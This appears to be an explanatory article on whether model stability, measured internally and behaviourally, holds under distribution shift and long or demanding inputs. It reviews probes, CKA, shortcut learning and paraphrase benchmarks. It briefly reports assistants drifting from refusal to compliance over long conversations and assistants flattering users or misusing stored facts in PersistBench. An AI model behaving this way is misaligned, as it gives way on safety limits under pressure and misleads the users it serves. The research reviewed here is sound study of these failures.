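# Does a model's internal stability carry over to unfamiliar contexts and unusual input loads?

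## What counts as a stable model, an unfamiliar context and an unusual load?

A trained AI model is stable when changes that should not matter leave its output, and the computation behind it, largely unchanged. Developers test for stability before release on inputs they collected or wrote. After release, the model receives different inputs, such as questions in another dialect, photographs from another camera, contracts hundreds of pages long, and insults. The tests are useful only to the extent that stability on the developers' inputs carries over to these new ones. Researchers now look for stability inside the model as well as in its answers, partly because they hope internal measurements will carry over better.

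### From a sentence to an answer

A language model is a neural network, which answers a question such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" through a long calculation governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then usually stay fixed while people use the model. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of this calculation in the transformer, the standard design.

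First, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" might become eight tokens: "Is", "Can", "berra", "the", "capital", "of", "Australia" and the question mark. A lookup table then replaces each token with a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers, according to *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026). Each list then passes through the model's 32 layers.

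Each layer adds two things to each token's list. A step called attention brings in information from that token and the ones before it, giving some of them more weight than others, so that the list at the question mark can come to carry something about Canberra. A feed-forward step then works on each list separately. For layer 12, in symbols:

h₁₂ = h₁₁ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

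These lists of numbers are the model's activations, and the pattern they form for a given input is the model's representation of that input. A six-word question split into eight tokens produces just over a million activations, because each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers for each token.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by another table, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, perhaps "Yes", adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again for the next token. Image classifiers and the networks inside weather models and robots have different inputs and outputs, but they also pass their input through layers of activations.

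### The answer, the conduct and the representation

Suppose a user rewrites the question as "Canberra is Australia's capital, right?" If the model still answers "Yes", its answer is stable under that change. Experimenters usually make many such changes and measure the share that flip the answer. They can also record the margin, which can shrink substantially before any answer flips. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin as the gap in log-probability between the chosen option and the most likely alternative.

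Behavioural stability covers both answers and conduct, and conduct takes longer to observe. An assistant may refuse a dangerous request at the first turn of a conversation and comply at the thirtieth, or start out polite and end up joining in a user's rage. Single-question tests will miss these changes. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) adopts a definition of robustness broad enough to include conduct, since it requires "adherence to intended behaviour" as well as consistent performance.

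Internal stability is the degree to which a model's representations (its activations and what they encode) stay the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. A model whose activations never changed would be useless, because some input changes should affect the representation. For example, if the user replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney", the representation should change because the right answer does.

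Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two networks can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations. Within a single model with fixed weights, a change in the output probabilities means the final activation must have changed too, because the last step of the calculation is always the same. The chosen word can still differ when the probabilities are unchanged, because the software often picks at random according to them. A change in representations doesn't necessarily change the answer, however. Wani and colleagues found that answers can stay the same while representations change in models that take images as well as text.

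### Unfamiliar contexts

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a model and those it now receives. Data of the same kind as the training set are in-distribution; data of a different kind are out-of-distribution, or OOD. To separate the main kinds of shift, write x for an input, y for its correct label and P for probability. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, uses an email spam filter as the example throughout:

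- Covariate shift changes the inputs, P(x), but leaves the relation between input and label, P(y|x), alone. The filter's users start to receive much longer emails from another time zone, though the signs of spam are what they always were.
- Label shift changes how common each class is, P(y), while each class looks the same as before, so that P(x|y) stays fixed. The developers trained the filter on a collection that was half spam, and in real mailboxes only one email in ten is spam.
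- Concept shift changes P(y|x) itself. The same emails arrive, but people have changed their minds about what counts as spam.

Label shift can make a spam filter less accurate. Suppose the word "winner" appears in 40% of spam and 2% of ordinary mail. In the developers' collection, which is half spam, an email containing the word is spam with probability 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. Where only one email in ten is spam, the probability falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.018), or about 69%. A filter that still treats the word as near-proof of spam will throw away a good deal of real mail.

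In concept shift, the correct label for an input changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same. Inspecting the pictures or the model's internals would not reveal the change, since identical inputs produce identical activations. Under a pure concept shift, a model can therefore be perfectly stable internally and wrong every time. In the chapter's milder, everyday example, Americans' names for soft drinks vary by region.

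Real shifts often mix these kinds. For language models, it can be hard to tell whether a shift has happened at all, because their training text is so large and varied that few requests are certainly outside it. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, therefore compare the prompts a model receives after release with only the prompts in its instruction-tuning data, the example requests and responses from which it learned to follow instructions. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) instead uses a small model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of stories generated by GPT-4. Those stories should contain no typing errors, so an input with typing errors is out-of-distribution by construction, and the experimenter can set the size of the shift by choosing how many words to misspell.

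A context includes more than the wording of the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new tools, new laws, new dialects and hostile styles of prompting among the shifts that a language model may encounter. For a machine in the physical world, the context also includes weather and roads. Makers of driverless cars specify an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they intend the car to drive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to show that this domain can differ from what the training data covers. A Chinese road sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it even though the network may have had too few pictures of that sign to learn it. "Unfamiliar" must therefore be defined relative to the training data, the test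 set or the conditions that the maker planned for.

### Unusual loads

Input load is how much a model must handle, and it comes in three sorts that call for different experiments.

The simplest kind of unusual load is a very long input. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the conversation so far and any attached documents. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of measurements by an independent tester, gives the window of Anthropic's leading model as one million tokens, enough for several novels. A model that accepts that many tokens may not use token 900,000 as well as token 900.

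A short input can also be a heavy load if it makes many demands. A single paragraph may contain ten rules about tone, format and forbidden words, all of which the model must follow at once. Demands also build up over a conversation, because the model is supposed to keep following earlier instructions as new ones are added. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats long inputs and conversations of many turns as distribution shifts, which seems correct because training data may contain few examples of either. Lengthening a prompt therefore also makes it a less familiar kind of input, and an experimenter has to work to separate the effect of length from the effect of unfamiliarity.

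Another kind of load is the number of requests a service handles at once. Servers commonly process requests from many users together in batches. Rising traffic doesn't change any one user's text, so x stays the same. Any effect on the answer has to come through the hardware, the software or the operator's decisions about how to handle the traffic.

### Measuring movement inside a model

The simplest measures compare two activations, one from the original input and one from the altered version. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

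cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a. The score is 1 when the activations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The score ignores length, so researchers often also report the straight-line distance between the two activations.

Neither the distance an activation moves nor the cosine similarity between its old and new values determines whether the answer will change. Suppose a model's final activation has only two numbers, and the model answers "Yes" when the first is above zero and "No" when it is below. The decision boundary is the vertical line where the first number equals zero. If a question produces the activation (3, 4) and a paraphrase produces (3, −4), the activation has moved a distance of 8. The cosine similarity is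 (9 − 16) / (5 × 5) = −0.28, which means the activation has turned by more than a right angle. But the first number is still 3, so the answer is still "Yes" and the margin, the distance from the boundary, is unchanged.

Suppose another question produces (0.1, 5) and its paraphrase produces (−0.1, 5). The distance between them is 0.2 and their cosine similarity is above 0.999. The change is very small by either measure, but the answer switches from "Yes" to "No".

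Real models have the same geometry in more dimensions. Leaving aside a rescaling step before the output, the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No" is h·(u_yes − u_no), where h is the final activation and each u is the column of the output table for that word. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only movement along the direction u_yes − u_no changes this difference. Movement in other directions can still make a third word more likely, and if it happens at layer 10, later layers may turn it into movement along u_yes − u_no. Judging whether an activation has moved "far" also requires a reference distance, and Wani and colleagues use the distance between the representations of unrelated images.

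A different approach compares whole sets of representations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the activations for n inputs in a table X, one row per input, and a second set of activations in a table Y, then subtract each column's average. CKA asks whether inputs that lie close together in X also lie close together in Y. Its simplest form is

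CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues designed it for comparing networks and layers, but X and Y can equally hold one model's activations for n prompts and for n altered versions of them.

CKA doesn't change when the whole cloud of points is rotated or uniformly stretched, or, because of the averaging step, when it is shifted. This is sensible for comparing two networks, whose axes are arbitrary, but it can mislead when comparing one network in two contexts. If a new context subtracted 10 from the first number of every activation in the two-number model, CKA would stay at exactly 1, even though every "Yes" with a first number below 10 would become a "No".

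Other measures track one property at a time. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which a concept, such as true versus false, appears to vary. One way to find it is to subtract the average activation for one class from the average for the other, as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does with successful and failed attempts at problems. The dot product of a new activation with that direction is its projection, a single number that places the input along the line. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Probes often use logistic regression, which also yields a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression fits the direction to all the training activations rather than to the two averages, and may separate the classes better. A successful probe shows that the activations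 contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is a perfect ranking, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the statements backwards. If three true statements score 3, 5 and 7 and two false ones score 1 and 4, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUC is 0.83.

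AUC depends only on how the scores rank the statements, so it can miss a shift in the scores when the context changes. With a cut-off of 4.5, this probe classifies four of the five statements correctly. If every score rises by 10, AUC is still 0.83, but the same cut-off now marks all five statements as true. An alarm based on that cut-off would stop working without any drop in AUC.

### The question as a test

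With these measures, an experiment can test whether stability transfers from one setting (A), such as short factual questions, to another (B), such as the same questions at the end of a long and hostile conversation. The experimenter measures internal stability in A across a range of models, or across a range of questions put to one model, and then checks whether greater stability in A predicts steadier behaviour in B. A single model that is steady in both settings proves little, because a less stable one might have behaved just as well in B. The internal measure should also predict behaviour in B better than the model's answers in A do, since those answers can be collected without examining its internals.

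It is easy to test only whether a probe still detects errors when the aim is to test whether it predicts the model's behaviour. Goel and colleagues put false intermediate results into arithmetic problems and use separate AUC scores for how well a probe detects an error and how well it predicts a wrong final answer. The scores can differ because a model may register an error and still recover from it. Similarly, if a probe can still tell true from false in setting B, it has stayed accurate, but that doesn't show that it can predict what the model does there. To test prediction, the experimenter has to fix the probe and its cut-off in setting A and score them against the model's behaviour in B.

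## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on unfamiliar data?

The simplest forecast of a model's accuracy in a new setting is its accuracy in the old one, and an internal measurement has to improve on that forecast. The simple forecast has done very well across large and varied collections of image classifiers. It does much worse at choosing between two good models, and it can fail for a large group of patients even when average accuracy looks fine.

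### Accuracy on the line

Before 2021, several research groups rebuilt well-known test sets by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models lost accuracy on the copies in a very regular way, and those that did better on the original also did better on the copy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely this pattern held. They trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours (which copies the label of the most similar training pictures) to modern neural networks.

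For each pair of datasets, the researchers independently trained many models on the familiar dataset, varying the design, the amount of training data and the random seed. They then tested every model on new images from the familiar dataset and on images from the unfamiliar one. They plotted each model as a point on a graph, with accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and accuracy on unfamiliar data on the vertical axis.

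The points fell close to a straight line once the researchers had stretched both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of z, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹ runs this backwards, so it turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The stretching helps because accuracy stops at 100%: a rise from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining errors, while a rise from 50% to 51% removes very few. The line has the form

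Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

In an invented shift with a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data has its probit score reduced by 0.5, from 1.28 to 0.78, which converts back to about 78% accuracy on unfamiliar data. For a model with 95% accuracy, the score falls from 1.64 to 1.14, or about 87%. The second model is five points more accurate on familiar data and nine points more accurate on unfamiliar data, though both models lose accuracy.

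The table gives some of Miller and colleagues' results. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar data, measured on the stretched scale, that the line accounts for.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) | CIFAR-10.2, a new set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
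| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | ImageNet-V2, a new set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from new camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

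Training a network for longer, changing its size or giving it more of the same data changed its accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but the network stayed on the line relating the two accuracies. A network trained on only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures was much less accurate on both test sets, but it still fell on the same line as the others.

Miller and colleagues offered a simple mathematical model of why this might happen. In it, two classes of input form round clouds in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier multiplies the input by a list of weights θ and uses the sign of the result to choose the class. For the first class, that result has average θ·μ and standard deviation σ|θ|, so the classifier's accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ|θ|)). The probit of its accuracy is therefore θ·μ / (σ|θ|).

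Now let the shift multiply the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also push the centres by an amount β along a random direction Δ of length 1. The new probit score is

(α/γ) · (old probit score) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / |θ|)

The last factor measures how closely the classifier's weights align with the random direction, and in d dimensions its typical size is 1/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the factor would be about 0.02. Every classifier therefore lands near one line with slope α/γ, however it was trained, as long as the training carried no information about Δ. In this model b is zero. Real images don't form round clouds, but the model helps explain some of the exceptions.

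### Effective robustness

If accuracy on familiar data lifts accuracy everywhere, a model can look robust merely because it is good. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed a way to separate the two. Let β(x) now stand for the unfamiliar accuracy that the line predicts for a model with familiar accuracy x. A model's effective robustness is what it achieves beyond that prediction:

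ρ = (unfamiliar accuracy) − β(familiar accuracy)

They illustrated the problem with two models. One model's accuracy falls from 80% on familiar data to 75% on unfamiliar data, and the other's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly better on the unfamiliar data, but the invented line above predicts only about 63% there for a model with 80% on familiar data, and about 78% for a model with 90%. Effective robustness is therefore +12 points for the first model and −2 for the second.

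Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Many of the models used a technique meant to make them robust, such as training on distorted images. On natural shifts, meaning unaltered photographs from other sources, most of these techniques gave an effective robustness of about zero. Success on artificial distortions such as noise and blur predicted success on natural shifts weakly at best. Only larger and more diverse training sets helped across several natural shifts, and they didn't help much. A network trained on 11,000 categories of image gained 2.1 points. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million Google images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.23.

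A technique with a positive ρ isn't necessarily useful, because it can still lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. Models hardened against adversarial examples (images with tiny pixel changes meant to mislead the model) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test built from neighbouring video frames. Yet hardening lowered one standard network's accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points. The hardened models lost less accuracy between the easy frames and the hard ones because they were already less accurate on the easy frames.

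### Shifts that break the line

For some of the shifts that Miller and colleagues tested, there was no usable linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. In the most worrying case, they trained networks to detect tumour tissue in microscope images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each design over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it considerably, though not completely.

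Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures was another exception, with an R² of only 0.44. In the cloud model, the linear relationship holds when a shift makes the clouds larger but not when it changes their shape. The noise changed their shape because it varied independently from pixel to pixel, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together. When the researchers used noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

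*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the trend can even reverse, with models that do better on familiar data doing worse on unfamiliar data. The study combined label noise (wrong labels in the training data) with nuisance features (properties of the input that are irrelevant to the task). In one experiment, a network had to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, using coloured digits whose colour partly matched the label. The researchers corrupted some of the labels and trained the network until it made no errors on its training set, which forced it to memorise the wrong labels too. In the unfamiliar test, colour matched the label less often. Networks that did better on familiar data also did better in this test when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were.

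A similar reversal appeared among more than 400 networks trained on satellite images. It disappeared when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the noisy labels.

A model can fit a mislabeled picture only by giving weight to incidental details, because nothing relevant in the picture explains the label. Suppose a linear classifier gives one relevant feature a weight of 1 and each of 100 irrelevant features a weight of 0.02. On familiar data, the irrelevant features vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and mostly cancel out. An input whose relevant feature equals 1 gets a score of about 1, give or take 0.2, and the classifier is nearly always right. If a new setting lowers every irrelevant feature by 1, the score drops by 2, to about −1, and the answer flips. With ten irrelevant features instead of 100, the score would drop by only 0.2.

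This also explains why training on more data can make a model less accurate on unfamiliar data. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and fitting them all makes the model use more irrelevant features. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, adding noisy data kept raising accuracy on familiar data while lowering it on unfamiliar data. The finding applies mainly to models trained to zero error on badly labelled data.

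### Averages that hide failures

Even when accuracy on unfamiliar data rises with accuracy on familiar data overall, it can fall for some group of inputs. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 X-rays, of which 800 are ordinary and 200 show an unusual condition. The model that did better at its previous hospital gets 90% of the ordinary X-rays right and 40% of the unusual ones, for a total of 80%. The other model gets 75% and 60%, for a total of 72%. The first model is more accurate overall but less accurate for the fifth of patients with the unusual condition.

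In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in standard datasets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which unfamiliar examples each model got right. They then used a search program to look for a subset of a given size on which accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data as badly as possible, or in the wrong direction. To avoid a result that held only for the models used in the search, they measured the final correlation on other models.

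Their strongest case was chest X-rays. The researchers trained models on four collections to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth. The correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 unfamiliar X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For wildlife photographs from a new camera, the correlation was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on about a sixth of it, which included more partly hidden animals and infrared images. The effect was much smaller for sketches, where the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the pictures.

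These subsets were not simply the hardest examples, because on the examples that most models got wrong, accuracy on familiar data had almost no relation to accuracy on unfamiliar data. The reversal also appeared, though more weakly, when the search used one family of network designs and the final test used another.

The search picks examples because they show a reversal, so its results don't measure how likely a hospital is to encounter such a group by chance. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, made the stronger claim that the best model in one setting could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in another. Those percentages match the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. At that level, models that do better in the first setting tend to do worse on the subset, but the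 best model isn't necessarily the worst there.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tried to use internal representations to find the images on which better models fail. They selected the unfamiliar images farthest from the familiar ones in the representation space of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. On these images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data was often still positive, sometimes more so than on a random selection. Distance in CLIP's space, at least, did not identify the images they sought, probably because it does not reflect which features the classifiers had associated with which labels.

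Vision-language models, which can classify pictures without training on the dataset being tested, did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the models may have trained on neither set, which would make both unfamiliar, or may have seen both on the web.

### Equal scores, different models

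In 2020 a large group at Google described a different reason to distrust a good test score. Models that fit the available data equally well can make very different predictions about conditions the data don't cover. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the peak of an epidemic from its first few weeks. In the standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference, not β and D separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 with D = 10, or 0.7 with D = 2. Both fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second.

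*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) used an example of this kind to introduce underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on familiar data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, determine which of these models the developers get.

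Researchers trained the same image network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so some networks got about 15% right and others about 25%. The small differences in ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict which network would be most accurate on the pixelated images. When the brightness was changed instead, accuracy varied by only 0.3 points between networks.

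Networks that are equally accurate on unfamiliar data can still give different answers. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and places, the networks had nearly identical accuracy, about 26%. But pairs of them gave different answers to half of the pictures on average, compared with a quarter of the ImageNet pictures from the same categories.

The effect also appeared in systems meant for real use. Ten versions of a network for diagnosing eye disease differed only in the seed for their final training stage. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. Every version's judgments correlated strongly with human ratings, at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between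 their gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' findings. Their models ranged from very poor to very good, and across a range that wide, accuracy on familiar data explains most of the differences in accuracy on unfamiliar data. But a developer choosing between finished models is usually comparing ones with the same accuracy on familiar data, which therefore can't explain any differences between them on unfamiliar data.

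Models also scatter around a well-fitting line more than a high R² suggests. Suppose R² is 0.95, as Taori and colleagues found for ObjectNet, and unfamiliar accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. The standard deviation around the line is then 0.5 × √0.05, or about 0.11. On the invented line, a model with 90% familiar accuracy has a forecast unfamiliar accuracy of 78%, but about one such model in twenty would score below 71% or above 84%.

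A line fitted to one shift also does not apply to the next. Finding a and b for a new setting requires testing many models on labelled data from it, although the rate at which models agree with one another can sometimes replace the labels. A new model must also resemble the models used to fit the line. In the wildlife experiment, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, so a line fitted to one group would have given wrong forecasts for the other.

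### Language models and reworded benchmarks

Recent models that take both images and text still lose accuracy on unfamiliar images. *OODBench* (2026) tested ten leading models and reports that all did significantly worse on its harder unfamiliar set than on familiar images. Several scored below 50%, the level of random guessing.

A language model that is strong on familiar data will tend to do well on different unfamiliar tests, so a good score on one may add little evidence about how it will do on the next. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore uses partial correlation, which removes the part of each unfamiliar score that familiar performance predicts, then checks whether the remainders are correlated. The idea is close to effective robustness, but it also requires a model's advantage to carry over from one unfamiliar test to another.

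Rewording questions is a more controlled test, because if a question keeps its meaning and correct answer, any change in the model's answer must come from the wording. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They gave the originals and paraphrases to 34 language models, keeping the answer options in the same order.

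Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the ranking of the models. Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order. But most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, 28 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. The average model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions across the six versions. The number of models that did worse somewhat overstates the decline, because even a small drop could count, and the researchers had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand.

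More accurate models were also more consistent, but only among those with more than about 15 billion parameters (weights). The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 for these models and −0.51 for smaller ones. Several of the small models had nearly identical scores close to 25%, the level of chance with four options, so they were probably choosing the same option number whatever the question. That would make their answers consistent under rewording but no more accurate than guessing.

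Memorisation may account for part of the drop in Lunardi and colleagues' study, since models could have seen the benchmark questions during training and memorised the original wording. But memorisation should mostly make models do worse on reworded questions, so it can't account for the gains reported in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), where models that fail the original question frequently succeed on a paraphrase. We would expect such gains if many questions leave the model with only a small margin between two options, so that a slight change in wording can change the answer either way.

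If rewording turns 10 of 100 answers from wrong to right and another 10 from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the answers have changed. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the two rates separately and tracing each change to the rewording that caused it.

A model's answers can be unstable even when its accuracy stays the same. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy. SlideChat, the most stable of the four, changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence framing the question varied.

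The wording of the answer options also affects scores. Benchmarks often score a model by the probability it gives to the text of each option, which penalises correct options that are phrased unusually. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by its best paraphrase instead. This narrowed the gap between languages such as English and Spanish, typically by lowering the higher score and raising the lower one, so part of the apparent difference in knowledge had come from phrasing. The tests included models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

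Some behaviours of newer models seem less sensitive to wording. *PersistBench* (2026) examines assistants that store facts about a user, and counts how often they bring up a stored fact where it doesn't belong or use it to flatter the user. On 50 samples, paraphrasing changed the rate of misplaced facts from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's rate of flattery stayed at 52%, or 26 samples, but different samples may have failed after the rewording.

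## Why do learned representations fail on unfamiliar inputs?

A network can fail on an unfamiliar input because it learned in training to rely on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer. It can also fail because its representation of a fact depends on the exact wording, or because a strange input produces only a weak signal in the later layers. Dependence on wording and weak signals show up in a model's activations, but reliance on the wrong feature may not, because a network can apply a wrong rule consistently.

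### Rules that work for the wrong reason

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on familiar test data but fails on unfamiliar data. The paper demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern but did no better than chance on pictures that broke it, because it had learned the shape's position instead of the shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the familiar pictures, since the moons were smaller, so tests on those pictures could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

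A classifier with two features is enough to show how a shortcut earns its weight. Suppose it has to tell cows (y = 1) from camels (y = −1). Feature x₁ describes the animal's shape, and x₂ describes the background, with grass positive and sand negative. In the training photographs both features equal y on average, but shape is harder to read: x₁ varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and x₂ with a standard deviation of only 0.5. The classifier computes

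score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers "cow" when the score is positive.

Training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. The first adjustment to each weight is proportional to the average of y times its feature. That average is 1 for both features, so the background initially gains weight as fast as the shape. The calculation doesn't use the fact that one feature describes the animal and the other the scenery. Later adjustments favour the less noisy feature. If the noise is independent and bell-shaped, the weights settle in proportion to one over the variance, which is 1 for shape and 1/0.5² = 4 for background.

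A cow in the training photographs then gets an average score of 1 + 4 = 5, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 16 × 0.25) = 2.24. The classifier's accuracy is Φ(5/2.24), or 98.7%. Now suppose people send in photographs of cows on beaches and camels in meadows, so that x₂ averages −y. The average score for a cow becomes 1 − 4 = −3, and accuracy falls to 9%.

| Background in use | Accuracy with both features | Accuracy with shape alone |
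|---|---|---|
| Matches the animal, as in training | 98.7% | 84% |
| Unrelated to the animal | 54% | 84% |
| Reversed | 9% | 84% |

On familiar data, the classifier that uses only shape looks much worse than the other. A shortcut can cause failure without being the more reliable feature. If shape and background were equally noisy, with a standard deviation of 1, the classifier using both would weight them equally, and its accuracy would be 92% in training and 50% after the reversal.

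Geirhos and colleagues recount that real networks fail on cows away from grass. They also describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the opportunity to learn such shortcuts, because cows usually do stand on grass.

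The problem also arises when the output is a number. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with a polynomial that approximates it, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880. The two differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, so no one could tell from slightly noisy measurements in that range which one produced the data. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

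Internal stability does not prevent this failure. In the beach photographs, x₂ still represents sand correctly, and a probe for the background would score as well as before. The relation between backgrounds and animals, which lies outside the network, has changed. An experimenter can expose the shortcut by deliberately separating animal and background, but not by checking that the activations remain stable under small changes.

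### Facts tied to their wording

Language models can also lose information when the form of the input changes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's activations still separate true statements from false ones as the wording gets stranger. The study used ten open models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some statements came from True-False, a collection of simple factual sentences. The researchers made the rest by joining each question from MMLU, OpenBookQA (which requires some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions) to one of its candidate answers.

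They then altered the statements in several ways. They added between one and five typing errors, or inserted stray punctuation as often as every five characters. They rearranged the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar the result was, they used the model's own perplexity,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(token i | the tokens before it) )

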